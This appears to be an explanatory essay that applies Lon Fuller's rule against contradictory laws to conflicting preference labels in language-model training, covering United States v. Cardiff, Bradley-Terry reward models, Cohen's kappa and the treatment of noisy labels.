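# Contradictory Preference Labels and Fuller's Rule Against Contradictory Laws

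## Fuller's rule against contradictory laws, and how preference labels train a model

AI companies train language models partly on comparisons. An annotator, who may be a person or another AI model, reads two responses to the same request and marks the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to respond in the way the annotator preferred. These choices, called preference labels, often conflict. One annotator rewards a behavior that another penalizes, and the same annotator may judge two nearly identical cases in opposite ways.

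In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller held that a legal system fails if its rules contradict one another. His requirement that rules not demand incompatible things of the people subject to them is the *non-contradiction principle*. Whether it bears on AI training depends on what conflicting preference labels are. They may be contradictory commands, noise from tired or careless annotators that averages out in a large enough sample, or records of real differences between people who want different things from a model. Each view leads to different expectations about what a model learns when training rewards it both for a behavior and for avoiding it, and to a different answer about who should settle the conflict.

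### King Rex and the eight principles

Fuller, who taught at Harvard Law School, introduced his principles through a story about a king named Rex who wants to be a great lawgiver and fails in eight ways. Rex first decides every dispute separately, and no general rule emerges. He then writes a code but keeps it secret. Next he tries ruling on each year's disputes after the year is over, then publishes a code that nobody can understand. Experts redraft it in clear language, but every provision is cancelled by another. Later versions demand the impossible, then change too fast for anyone to follow, and finally Rex's judgments have nothing to do with his own code. Fuller's eight principles reverse these failures: laws should be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey, reasonably stable, and enforced as written. Harmon (2025), in *Declaring Law*, an article on law as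 a form of communication, adopts the philosopher David Luban's wording of the eight principles, which states the consistency principle as "Laws must not contradict one another."

Fuller called the eight principles an "internal morality of law," and the English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart objected to the word *morality*. As Harmon recounts it, Hart saw the principles as rules of efficiency, and thought rules for effective poisoning could meet all eight. Their disagreement hardly matters for the non-contradiction principle, since a lawmaker who issues contradictory rules is doing the job badly on either view.

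Fuller's view of the person under the law matters more for AI. He took that person to be a responsible agent, someone who can understand rules, follow them and answer for breaking them. Where that is false, the principles lose their point, and in Fuller's words, "we no longer judge a man, we act upon him." He also distinguished law from managerial direction, in which a superior gives subordinates detailed instructions for carrying out the superior's own goals. Training a model looks a good deal like managerial direction, and it is far from obvious that a model in training is a responsible agent. Applying Fuller's principles to labels therefore needs a separate argument.

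### "Contradictions in the Laws"

The principle gets about five pages, 65 to 70 in the revised edition of 1969. Fuller spent the first of them on an idea he thought mistaken, that spotting a contradiction between laws is a simple exercise in logic. He imagined a statute with two provisions. Car owners must put new license plates on their cars on January 1, and it is a crime to do any work on January 1. An owner who obeys one provision breaks the other. Yet to order a man to do something and then punish him for doing it violates no law of logic. It only makes no sense if the aim was to guide his conduct. A man whom officials regularly punish for doing as they told him will not respond well to their next order, and the attempt to govern him by rules will fail. (If the aim was to give him a nervous breakdown, Fuller added, it might succeed.)

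Logic is also a poor guide to what happens to the two rules afterward, because contradictory laws can both remain valid, while contradictory statements cannot both be true. The philosopher Peter Suber's *Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990) quotes Fuller's description of such laws as "laws that fight each other, though without necessarily killing one another off." Both provisions about January 1 can stay on the books until a court decides how to fit them together. It might treat installing the plates as an exception to the ban on work, or excuse the owner who stayed indoors. Logic doesn't determine when the court should stop, either, and Fuller warned that a judge who kept reconciling laws would end up trying to remake the whole body of statutes.

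Suber takes Fuller to mean that inconsistency in law is entirely a matter of policy, and he gives an example from the law of wills. Someone's earlier will leaves an heir $1,000, and a later will, otherwise identical, leaves the same heir $2,000. Nobody could tell from the two amounts alone whether the wills conflict or the heir should collect $3,000. Courts presume that the gifts add up, unless someone shows otherwise, because they want to know what the dead person intended.

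### *United States v. Cardiff*

Fuller's real example was *United States v. Cardiff* (1952), a U.S. Supreme Court case. The defendant was president of a company that processed apples in Yakima, Washington, for shipment to other states. Federal agents asked to inspect his factory at reasonable hours, and he refused. A trial court convicted and fined him under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and a court of appeals reversed the conviction.

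Section 301(f) of the Act made it a crime to refuse "entry or inspection as authorized by section 704." Section 704 authorized federal officers to enter and inspect a factory at reasonable times, but only "after first making request and obtaining permission" from the owner, operator or custodian. Together, the two sections made it a crime to refuse an inspection that the officers had no authority to make unless the owner agreed.

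Justice William O. Douglas, writing for the Court, considered two readings of the statute. Under the court of appeals' reading, the crime was withdrawing permission after giving it. That reading contains no contradiction, but Douglas thought it would "breed a host of problems." He asked whether a manager who had once agreed to an inspection would be a criminal for refusing a different one long afterward. The Department of Justice wanted a broader reading, on which any refusal at a reasonable hour was a crime. It argued that factory inspections turned up about 80 percent of violations and that the government had too few inspectors to rely on random samples of finished goods. Douglas accepted that this might be true but said it did not help the Court make sense of the statute. He called the Department's reading "equally treacherous because it gives conflicting commands," since it made inspection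 depend on consent but also made withholding consent a crime.

Douglas concluded that section 301(f), however one read it, did not give a factory manager fair warning that withholding consent was a crime. He compared vague criminal statutes to the laws of Caligula, the Roman emperor who reputedly posted a tax law in letters too small to read. The Court upheld the reversal, with Justice Jackson concurring in the result and Justice Burton dissenting. The next year Congress rewrote section 704 so that inspectors had to give notice but no longer needed permission.

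The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Cardiff* rested on fair warning, so it falls slightly short of holding that contradictory laws are void. Douglas used the phrase "conflicting commands" only for the Department's reading, but his objection about fair warning also covered the reading that contained no contradiction. Fuller noticed this too. He thought the narrower reading was perfectly logical, because nobody has to make a promise, but a person who makes one may have to keep it. As Suber reports the argument, a coherent interpretation was available, but the Court voided the conviction because it saw the issue as one of fairness and notice. Suber also remarks in a note that the outcome better fulfilled the legislature's purposes, which is hard to reconcile with the opinion, since Douglas ruled against the government while conceding that it might be right about what enforcement needed.

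### Direct and joint-compliance contradictions

Suber, summarizing the legal scholar Allan Murray-Jones, lists four tests that courts use to decide whether two laws conflict. Two of them are useful here. Under the *deontic* test, two laws are inconsistent if one forbids what the other permits. Under the *compliance* test, they are inconsistent if nobody could obey both at the same time.

The compliance and deontic tests give different results for *Cardiff*. On the Department's reading, a manager who said yes to every inspector would break no law, so the two sections pass the compliance test. They fail the deontic test because section 704 apparently allowed him to say no and section 301(f) punished him for it. Strictly speaking, then, the "conflicting commands" were a permission and a prohibition. The license-plate statute fails both tests. Suber prefers the deontic test because he considers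 it the minimal one and the others special cases of it. But he thinks the compliance test suits criminal statutes best, since people need clear notice of criminal laws and must be able to obey them.

The plainest violation of Fuller's rule is a *direct contradiction*, in which one rule requires an act and another forbids the same act, for the same person in the same circumstances. Whenever both rules apply, the person must break one. In a *joint-compliance contradiction*, a person can obey both rules in most situations but not in a particular one. Suber borrows an example from the legal scholar A.M. Honoré, in which a drunk truck driver has to return her truck to the depot by 5 p.m. If she drives, she violates the traffic laws, and if she doesn't, she violates her contract. Neither rule contains a drafting error, and she could obey both if she were sober.

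Courts do not always rescue people from such traps. Suber observes that we feel less urgency about saving the driver because she got into the dilemma through her own fault. Courts will normally enforce the pollution statute against a manufacturer who can fill her orders only by polluting beyond the legal limit, although a judge occasionally improvises a schedule that gives her a generous period to comply. The common law also contains many inconsistent rules that judges leave standing. A judge ranks one above another for the case at hand, and the next judge may reverse the ranking. This spares the defendant from being held to both rules at once, but it does little for a citizen who consults the law beforehand to find out what she may do.

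Consistency is a property of a set of rules, while most of Fuller's other principles can be checked one rule at a time, and this difference matters for labels. A reader can check whether a rule is clear or public by looking at that rule alone, but checking consistency requires comparing it with other rules. For example, "owners may refuse entry" and "owners must admit inspectors" are each unobjectionable, but they conflict when one legal system contains both.

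Whether the single statute in *Cardiff* is one law that contradicts itself or several laws that conflict depends on what counts as one law, and legal theorists have answered that differently. According to the article *Validity and Legal Conflicts*, the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen divided legal systems into norms that direct officials to impose sanctions when certain conditions hold, and on his scheme no two such norms can conflict. Divided this way, the license-plate statute contains no contradiction, because it tells officials to punish owners who lack new plates and to punish people who work on January 1, and officials can do both. The car owner is no better off, because the scheme describes only what officials must do. Anyone who reports that a body of rules is free of contradictions has therefore already chosen what to count as a rule and whose compliance to check.

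### How a label trains a model

Preference training starts with a model that can already answer requests. The model receives a *prompt*, the text a user typed, and produces two responses, A and B. An *annotator*, or rater, judges which is better, and that judgment is the label. The prompt, the two responses and the label together make one *preference pair*. Developers collect thousands of these pairs, sometimes millions.

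Even a million pairs cover a tiny fraction of what a model might be asked, so developers commonly use them to train a second model, the *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single numerical score. Training adjusts the reward model until the responses annotators preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. It can then score responses that no annotator has seen.

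In the last step the language model itself changes. Researchers call it the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning for anything that assigns probabilities to possible actions, which here are responses. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts probability toward the kinds of response that score well. Left alone, this process can end in strange text that happens to earn high scores. Developers therefore subtract a penalty when the policy moves away from the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. Training maximizes the average value of

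r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

where x is the prompt, y is the response and r is the score. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets how heavily departures from the reference model count. Some methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy straight from the pairs. The best known of them, direct preference optimization, still makes the same assumption about where labels come from.

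That assumption is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It holds that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their two scores:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that an annotator picks A is 50 percent. If A's score is one point higher, the chance is about 73 percent, and if it is two points higher, about 88 percent. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, which depends only on the difference between the scores.

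To fit the scores, developers minimize a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the reward model predicted the labels. For a single pair it is

loss = −log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model scores A two points higher than B. If the annotator also chose A, the loss is about 0.13, and training barely moves the scores. If the annotator chose B, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the gap the other way, roughly seven times as hard. So a label that contradicts what the reward model has learned so far has a large effect on the next adjustment. If the same pair appears in the data twice with opposite labels, the two labels push the gap in opposite directions.

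Neither formula has a term for the annotator. The reward model gets a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but not who judged them, when, why or under what instructions. A judge who faces two conflicting rules can at least look up who enacted each one and when. Standard preference training discards the equivalent information about labels before it starts, even where the developer has it on file.

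### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The obvious way to measure conflict is to have two annotators judge the same pairs and count how often they agree. The count is misleading by itself, since two people flipping coins would agree about half the time. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, now called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the annotators agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each one uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for agreement below it.

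Suppose two annotators judge 100 pairs. Both prefer A on 40 of them and both prefer B on 30. On another 20 the first annotator picks A and the second picks B, and on the last 10 the first picks B and the second picks A. They agree on 70 pairs, so p_o is 0.70. The first annotator picked A 60 percent of the time and the second 50 percent. By chance they would both pick A on 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 percent of pairs and both pick B on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 percent, so p_e is 0.50. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

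The correction matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators each mark the same 100 single responses as safe or unsafe. Both mark 86 as safe and 2 as unsafe, and they disagree on the other 12, with each annotator marking six of those as safe. They agree 88 percent of the time. But each marks 92 responses as safe, so they would agree on about 85 percent by chance, and kappa is only about 0.18. They agree very little about which responses are unsafe, which is presumably what they were hired to identify. The problem is usually milder with preference pairs, because developers can shuffle the order of the two responses so that each annotator picks the first one about half the time. Chance agreement is then close to 50 percent, and kappa is roughly twice the raw agreement minus one.

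Kappa measures how much annotators disagree, but not why. Two careless annotators can produce the same kappa as two careful annotators with opposite tastes.

### Four ways preference data can conflict

*Contradictory labels* are opposite verdicts on the same preference pair, or on pairs that do not differ in any relevant way. Somebody has to decide which differences are relevant, much as somebody has to decide what counts as one law. Contradictory labels get into preference data in several ways. The examples that follow are invented.

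The most familiar is *between-annotator disagreement*, in which different annotators give opposite verdicts on the same pair. A user writes that she is thinking of quitting her job to finish a novel. Response A encourages her, and response B asks how many months of rent she has saved. One annotator finds B cold and picks A; another finds A irresponsible and picks B. If both labels go into the data, the reward model gets a direct contradiction. Often, though, a developer pays for only one verdict per pair, and then the data contain whichever annotator happened to draw that item, with no sign that anyone would have disagreed. (How often annotators do disagree is something researchers have measured, and the rates come up under the view that disagreement records real differences.)

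A single annotator, whether a person or an AI model, can also give incompatible verdicts on the same or closely similar items, which is called *within-annotator inconsistency*. For example, an annotator might prefer a short explanation of how vaccines work to a long one on Monday, then prefer the long one on Thursday when she sees the same pair in reverse order. She may have been tired, she may favor whichever response she reads first, or she may have no settled view about length and have made one up each time. A developer can detect the inconsistency only by showing her some items twice. Kappa can then measure the agreement between her Monday and Thursday verdicts, just as it does between two people's.

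Preference data can conflict even when every annotator is careful and consistent, because different subsets were labeled under different instructions. For example, a developer might tell annotators in March to prefer responses that send questions about drug doses to a pharmacist. In September, after users complain, the developer tells them to prefer responses that give the dose printed on the package, and then trains on both batches together. Changes in law create a similar conflict. Suber points out that, by the deontic test, every substantive change in the law is inconsistent with what came before. But when Congress rewrote section 704, the new text replaced the old, whereas the March labels stay in the training set until someone removes them.

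Instructions can also conflict in the way the truck driver's obligations did. Suppose one team is told to pick the more helpful response, and another is told to pick the less harmful one. For a question about bread recipes, the two teams will nearly always choose the same response. For a question about how to open a locked door without a key, the first team picks the clear explanation and the second picks the refusal. Neither instruction is faulty on its own, and a developer who read both might see no conflict until they saw that prompt.

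The last kind of conflict is a *cycle*, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Suppose an annotator compares three replies to a user whose dog has died. She prefers A to B because A is shorter, B to C because B has better practical advice, and C to A because C is kinder. Each pair appears only once, so a search for opposite verdicts on the same pair would miss the conflict among the three labels. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a cycle, because the three gaps, r_A − r_B, r_B − r_C and r_C − r_A, add up to zero and so cannot all be positive. With one label for each comparison, the reward model fits the labels best by giving all three replies the same score, which predicts a 50% chance of either reply winning each comparison.

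Preference labels can form a cycle even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose three people rank the same three replies from best to worst, one as A, B, C, another as B, C, A, and the third as C, A, B. If the developer settles each comparison by majority vote, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem for elections in 1785.

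## The view that contradictory labels are contradictory commands

Suppose a user writes, "I took two extra-strength acetaminophen tablets four hours ago and my headache is back. Can I take two more?" Response A tells her to wait until six hours after her last dose and gives the daily maximum. Response B tells her that dosing depends on her medical history and that she should ask a pharmacist. The developer's only guideline on the subject is to prefer the response that helps the user most without putting her health at risk. Two raters disagree, and both of their labels go into the training data. One picks A because the bottle gives the same instructions and a user who gets no answer will probably guess. The other picks B because the model has no information about her liver.

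If labels are commands, the model is in the same position as the car owner under Fuller's license-plate statute, because the developer has told it both to rank A above B and to rank B above A.

Nobody seems to have made this argument in full. Legal scholars and computer scientists have compared raters to judges and developers to lawmakers, and one group has borrowed Fuller's consistency principle, but none of them applies it to preference labels. The version here is therefore a reconstruction.

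### The case for treating labels as law

The argument depends on the premise that the training signal is what changes the model. Writing a guideline does not alter the numbers that determine a model's responses, and in ordinary preference training the policy never receives the guideline. It receives rewards derived from labels, and those rewards make frank answers about painkillers more or less likely. Fuller's principle protects the power of rules to guide conduct. If only labels guide a model's conduct during training, then the labels are its laws, and the principle applies to them.

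Fuller might have objected to the premise that the labels are the law, since a legal realist would hold it. Harmon notes that Fuller disagreed with the realists and accused them of turning legal study into a game of guessing what judges would do. Fuller could answer that citizens can read a statute and judges can get it wrong. His principle that officials must enforce laws as written would make little sense otherwise. That answer is much weaker when the model never receives the statute, so the premise is more plausible for models than for people.

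This view becomes less plausible when developers train models on the specification itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a long statement of how Claude should think and behave, and describes it as "written primarily for Claude." Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that some other systems can look up their specifications and reason about them before answering. Such models have a written specification to go by as well as preference labels, and the two can conflict.

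There is also some evidence that labels shape a reward model more reliably than they shape the policy, so the premise looks safer as a claim about reward models. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) inferred how human raters ranked 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty," from their choices when principles conflicted, then measured how many pairs of principles a model ranked in the opposite order. On a dataset of harmlessness labels collected by Anthropic, two reward models trained on the human labels reversed about 14 and 21 percent of the pairs. The language model Llama-3 8B reversed 69 percent before preference training and 71 percent after it, and Mistral-7B went from 39 to 44 percent. Those changes are within the margin of error, so training had not visibly brought either policy closer to the raters' priorities. However, Buyl and colleagues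 asked each model which of two responses was better, which may not predict what it would write on its own.

If the premise is granted, the developer fits the lawmaker's role easily. Anthropic describes *Claude's Constitution* (2026) as "the final authority" on its vision for Claude and aims to keep its other guidance and training consistent with it. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, summarizes the document's answer to who decides as "Anthropic decides." Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, object that under a state constitution different people write, enforce and interpret the laws, whereas Anthropic drafts, applies and revises its own document. They are criticizing the word *constitution*, but their description also makes Anthropic look much like King Rex, who both wrote the code and judged the cases.

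The specification and the rater guidelines take the place of the statute. Anthropic's earlier training method comes close to demonstrating Fuller's point. In *constitutional AI*, an AI model does the labeling by consulting a list of written principles. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that the model pulls one principle from the list each time it compares two responses. If one principle favors direct help and another favors referral to experts, the painkiller question could get either label depending on which principle is pulled, much as a verdict could vary if a court picked a section of the code at random before each trial.

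Labels correspond to verdicts. Raters and judges both apply broad principles to cases that the drafters did not foresee, and must choose when those principles conflict. But a judge hears relatively few cases and usually has a higher court above her, while a rater makes many small choices that nobody reviews. Buyl and colleagues warn that deployment can repeat the results across millions of conversations before anyone can correct them.

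The mapping is weakest where it treats the model as a legal subject. Fuller had in mind a person who understands a rule and decides whether to follow it. Kolt and colleagues discuss a related idea from Hart, the "internal point of view" of someone who accepts the law as a standard for her own conduct and does not merely want to avoid punishment. They suggest that developers might try to build AI systems that take this point of view. But preference training changes a model's tendencies directly, whether or not anything in the model could accept a rule or fear a penalty. A defender of the mapping does better to drop the claim that the model is a subject in Fuller's sense and keep the claim about guidance.

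### What carries over from *Cardiff*

The question of guidance does carry over from *Cardiff*, where a factory manager was convicted of refusing an inspection that the law let him refuse. The conflict between labels is in one way worse than his, because he could have avoided conviction by admitting every inspector, but no ranking of A and B satisfies both raters. Ranking A first violates one label, ranking B first violates the other, and a tie violates both. The labels therefore fail the compliance test as well as the deontic one, as the license-plate statute did.

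In another way the conflict is milder, because the two labels concern only A and B, and the policy can write something else. A third response might give the waiting time and the daily limit, then name the conditions, such as liver disease or heavy drinking, in which the user should call a pharmacist first. Both raters might prefer that to A or B.

Fair warning, which decided *Cardiff*, is a much more doubtful reason to object to contradictory labels. A warning is useful to someone who can plan around it and who stands to suffer if she gets it wrong, and it is hard to see an adjustment to a model's numbers as a punishment. If notice did matter here, the objection would apply to every label, contradictory or not. A rater judges a response after the model has written it, so every label would count as a retroactive law, and Fuller objected to those as well. Hardly anyone thinks that judging responses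 after the fact is a defect in training. Fuller's whole list therefore can't be applied to training. The principles that still apply are the ones that help a signal guide the model, and they apply for the reason Hart gave, as rules of efficiency.

Some people who work on or with the model do have a claim to fair warning. Buyl and colleagues note that OpenAI selected its labelers partly by how well they agreed with its own researchers. A rater who loses work over a guideline that supports either answer has a complaint much like the factory manager's. Organizations that build on the model may have one too. Klaassen and Schroeder ask what recourse a hospital or newsroom would have if Anthropic revised its rules after they had built their work around Claude. Suber says predictability is one of the main reasons to want consistent laws, because people rely on them when they plan.

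### Fuller in AI alignment research

Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) at Duke University make the most direct use of Fuller in *Beyond Preferences*. They developed a method for drafting an AI constitution, a list of principles for a model, from what people say they want. They drew on the reasons raters gave for their choices and on general statements of values from a survey. They evaluated the result by its generality, clarity and coherence, criteria taken partly from *The Morality of Law*. They define a constitution as coherent if its principles "can exist simultaneously without contradictions."

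Fifty-one people compared a ten-principle constitution made this way with one that an older method had inferred from preference labels alone. About a third rated the two equally coherent, and 74 percent of the rest favored the new one. The comparison measured how coherent a short list looks to readers, and nobody searched for prompts on which two of the principles would conflict. Rules can look coherent when read and still conflict in a particular case, as the two rules facing Fuller's car owner did on January 1.

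Bell and colleagues did not apply the coherence criterion to labels, although labels are among their inputs. Their method scores a candidate principle by how often it predicts the raters' choices where it is relevant. If two raters disagree about the painkiller question, a principle favoring frank answers predicts only one of their choices correctly, and its score drops a little. Where the raters' votes produced no majority, the researchers broke the tie at random. The constitution can therefore be coherent even when labels conflict, because the conflict can disappear before the constitution exists.

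Kolt and colleagues cite Fuller on the rule of law and on whether unjust laws are laws at all, but they don't use his rule against contradiction. In their survey, they raise as an open question what AI systems that are supposed to follow the law should do when it is ambiguous, inconsistent or contested. They answer that legal systems have partial remedies, including precedent and rules for making and interpreting rules. They also observe that Anthropic's original constitution for Claude contained conflicting values and little guidance on resolving the conflict, but this observation doesn't cover preference labels.

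*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is more relevant to preference labels, reports that changing the strategy for interpreting a rule can substantially change a model's behavior even when the rule and the situation stay the same. A workshop version of the research, *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, describes two ways of simulating a panel of reasonable judges. One uses five different models, and the other gives a single model twelve interpretive strategies drawn from law. The researchers treat greater disagreement among the judges as a sign of a more ambiguous rule.

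A rival diagnosis of the painkiller case is that, if both raters read the guideline reasonably, the developer has broken Fuller's principle of clarity and the guideline contains no contradiction. This seems right about the guideline, which neither requires nor forbids a frank answer and doesn't specify how much risk is too much. The contradiction appears when two people apply it. Whether to call the problem vagueness or contradiction therefore depends on whether the law is the guideline or the labels.

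### A label is a verdict and not a rule

A label settles one comparison and announces no rule, so two opposite labels look more like inconsistent precedents than like clauses of a bad statute. Common-law systems tolerate inconsistent precedents. Suber writes that judges prefer to reconcile them piecemeal, even though each repair may create a new conflict with a related case. Writing a code would often resolve the conflicts all at once, but many lawyers have resisted codification in fields such as tort law, which deals with compensation for injuries. Suber takes their resistance to show that they prefer flexibility even if it brings more inconsistency. He distinguishes contradictions that a legal system accepts from those it has overlooked, but he thinks it accepts a great many. If judges can work with innumerable inconsistent rules, it is not obvious why a reward model should need consistent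 labels.

The reply is that a common-law judge ranks the conflicting precedents, so the defendant is judged under only one of them. Standard preference training applies both labels to the same model, and nobody decides which one governs.

A defender can also deny that verdicts and rules are so separate. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) treats a law as having no real meaning until someone applies it to a concrete case, and connects this to the ban on advisory opinions in American federal courts. A reward model generalizes from cases further than any judge does, because it converts a finite set of verdicts into scores for responses that no rater has seen.

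Labels come without reasons, so the same label can support different general lessons. Bell and colleagues give an example in which a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response apologizes for not speaking the language and asks the user to rephrase in English. A longer response asks what "flurk" and "glooben" mean. The rater preferred the longer response, and anyone looking only at the label might conclude that she valued detail, but she had found the shorter one a little snarky. Similarly, a rater who chose B in the painkiller case might have disliked A's tone and had no objection to frank advice about doses. Her label would then contradict the other rater's even though their reasons were compatible.

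So the reply shows that the conflict reaches the model, which a well-run court would prevent, but it doesn't show that a few conflicts ruin the training signal. According to Harmon, Fuller thought that failing to meet the principles can defeat the law's purpose completely or only to a degree. The common law suggests that the failure can be quite large before people can no longer follow the law.

### Many raters and one developer

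Fuller's principle seems to apply only when a single lawgiver issues both of the contradictory commands. Two raters who prefer different answers have not contradicted themselves, any more than two people who vote for different candidates have.

But a whole Congress passed the *Cardiff* statute, and nobody excused it on the ground that different members might have cared about different sections. A statute counts as one lawmaker's product because a single institution enacted it. The developer is the equivalent institution for labels, because it hires the raters, writes their instructions and combines their answers in one loss. This holds even if the developer's employees don't all share the same view. An article in Lawfare describes a kind of assembly line for model behavior, in which one team writes high-level rules, others handle particular policies such as political speech, and product teams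 bring in feedback from users, all for the same model.

This reply is enough to establish who is responsible, but it is less convincing about what the labels mean, especially when the developer never tried to legislate. For the harmlessness dataset mentioned earlier, Anthropic largely let its crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, and said it hoped to benefit from diverse data and "the wisdom of the crowd." Labels gathered this way resemble answers to an opinion poll. The developer may regret putting opposite answers into one loss, but it would be odd to accuse it of issuing contradictory commands, because it asked the raters for their opinions and they weren't applying a law.

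### Which cases count as the same

Opposite labels sometimes mark a distinction that a good rule ought to make. A may be the better response to the painkiller question if an adult asks it on a general chat service, while B may be better if the question comes through a clinic's website for patients with liver disease. Lawyers call this distinguishing a case, and they can do it dishonestly. Suber mentions "tortured attempts to distinguish cases" whose outcome a judge dislikes. Calling two labels contradictory therefore requires a standard for when two cases are the same.

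A workable test has two parts. The first is whether the cases differ in a way that the guideline, or a reason the rater would be willing to state, makes relevant. A liver condition would count, unlike a different user name. The second is whether the difference appears in what the model receives. Suppose the second rater knew that the question came from the clinic's website, but the data record only the question and the two responses. The labels are then consistent given the setting, but contradictory in the data the model receives. The missing fact is *hidden context*, something that changes the verdict but does not appear in the data. In Fuller's terms, the problem is then one of publicity rather than consistency, because the developer has a sensible rule but keeps part of it secret.

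Buyl and colleagues offer a way to sort the cases that pass this test. They compare each pair of responses against a list of principles. The result is *consensus* if at least one principle favors a response and none favors the other, *conflict* if two principles favor different responses, and *indifference* if no principle favors either. The choice between "Take an aspirin" and "See a doctor," for instance, is a conflict because the principle of being helpful favors the first and the principle of referring people to experts favors the second.

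When two raters give opposite labels under consensus, one of them has departed from the principles, which is a failure to enforce the law as written. Under conflict, both may be applying the principles faithfully but ranking them differently, and the idea of contradictory commands fits this case best. Under indifference, there is no command for either rater to contradict.

In the two safety datasets that Buyl and colleagues examined, principles conflicted on only 15 to 20 percent of response pairs. Human labels went against a consensus among the principles in 28.9 percent of consensus cases in the Anthropic data and 14.4 percent in PKU-SafeRLHF. Both results depend on the principles chosen. The researchers took their 21 principles from an earlier project and had GPT-4o judge which response each one favored, so the 28.9 percent measures raters against rules they had not been given. A longer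 list would probably turn some indifference into consensus or conflict. The figures also don't measure how often two raters gave opposite labels to the same pair. But they suggest that conflicts between written principles could account for only a minority of the disagreements, even in safety data, unless raters disagree far more often on pairs where the principles conflict than on the rest.

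## The view that disagreement is noise that averages out

If written principles conflict on only a minority of pairs, many of the opposite labels on the other pairs may be mistakes. Raters misread responses, click the wrong button and get tired. On this view, each pair has one truly better response, and each label is an imperfect measurement of which it is. A wrong label then has no more authority than a misprint in a statute book, and Fuller's principle doesn't apply to it. The remedy is to collect more labels for each pair so that the errors average out.

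### What a 60/40 split tells the reward model

The Bradley-Terry model does not require raters to agree. Suppose 100 raters judge the painkiller question, and 60 pick the frank answer, A, while 40 pick the referral to a pharmacist, B. The reward model's average loss is lowest when it predicts a 60 percent chance of A, which puts A's score ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, above B's. If all 100 had picked A, no finite gap would fit best, because the loss would keep falling as the gap grew. The 40 dissenting labels are therefore useful, because without them the reward model would learn a mild preference as an overwhelming one.

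Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, distinguish this kind of uncertainty, where the responses are close and raters could go either way, from mislabeling, where a rater's label is the reverse of the correct one. Random mislabeling at any rate below half moves every split toward 50/50 but not past it. If 90 percent of correct labels would favor A and one label in five flips at random, A still gets 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent of the labels. The best-fitting gap shrinks from about 2.2 points to 1.0, but A stays ahead.

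### Five raters who are each right 70 percent of the time

The Marquis de Condorcet, who described voting cycles in 1785, also gave the classic argument for trusting a majority. Suppose five raters judge a pair independently, and each has a 70 percent chance of picking the better response. The chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 30.9 percent. The chance is 36.0 percent for exactly four and 16.8 percent for all five, so the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. A majority of 11 such raters would be right about 92 percent of the time, and a majority of 25 about 98 percent.

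Averages over large groups can be very stable. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), 30 new people re-rated 30 items, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.98 with those of an earlier group. With another 30 people and slightly different wording, the correlation was 0.97. But the participants were judging how likely something was, and that question may have a more settled answer than which reply is nicer.

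Developers often pay for only one verdict per pair, so they can't take a majority vote on each pair. A defender of the noise view can answer that the reward model pools labels across pairs. If raters usually prefer frank answers to questions about ordinary medicines, those labels will outweigh a few stray ones for evasive answers, even if no pair appears twice. That seems right for broad patterns, but pooling doesn't tell the developer which labels are wrong. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculated how accurately anyone could identify a wrong label from that label alone. Even someone who knew the true scores, and initially thought a flip as likely as not, would err with probability 1/(1 + e^d), where d is the gap between the scores. For a gap of two points, that is 12 percent. For the 0.41-point gap in the painkiller example,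 it is 40 percent, which is not much better than guessing.

### Correcting for labels that are probably wrong

Statisticians worked on unreliable judges long before anyone trained a chatbot. In 1979 A.P. Dawid and A.M. Skene showed how to estimate each observer's error rate from the pattern of disagreements, without knowing the right answers. In 2013 Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues proved that a classifier can learn from randomly flipped labels if its loss function allows for the flip rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the version for preference training:

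corrected loss = [(1 − ε) · L(label as given) − ε · L(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

Here L is the ordinary loss and ε is the share of labels that flip. At a flip rate of 20 percent, the formula multiplies the loss on the given label by 1.33 and subtracts 0.33 times the loss on the reversed label. Averaged over random flips, the result equals the loss on clean labels. The formula divides by zero at a flip rate of 50 percent, where the labels are random and carry no information about the clean labels.

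The formula needs a flip rate, which the developer isn't given. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, looked for the bad labels directly. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a policy on a reward model learned from human labels.) The team trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic comparisons in different random orders, then averaged the ten gaps between the two responses' scores for each pair. On about 25 percent of pairs, the response the rater had rejected scored higher on average, even though the models had trained on that label.

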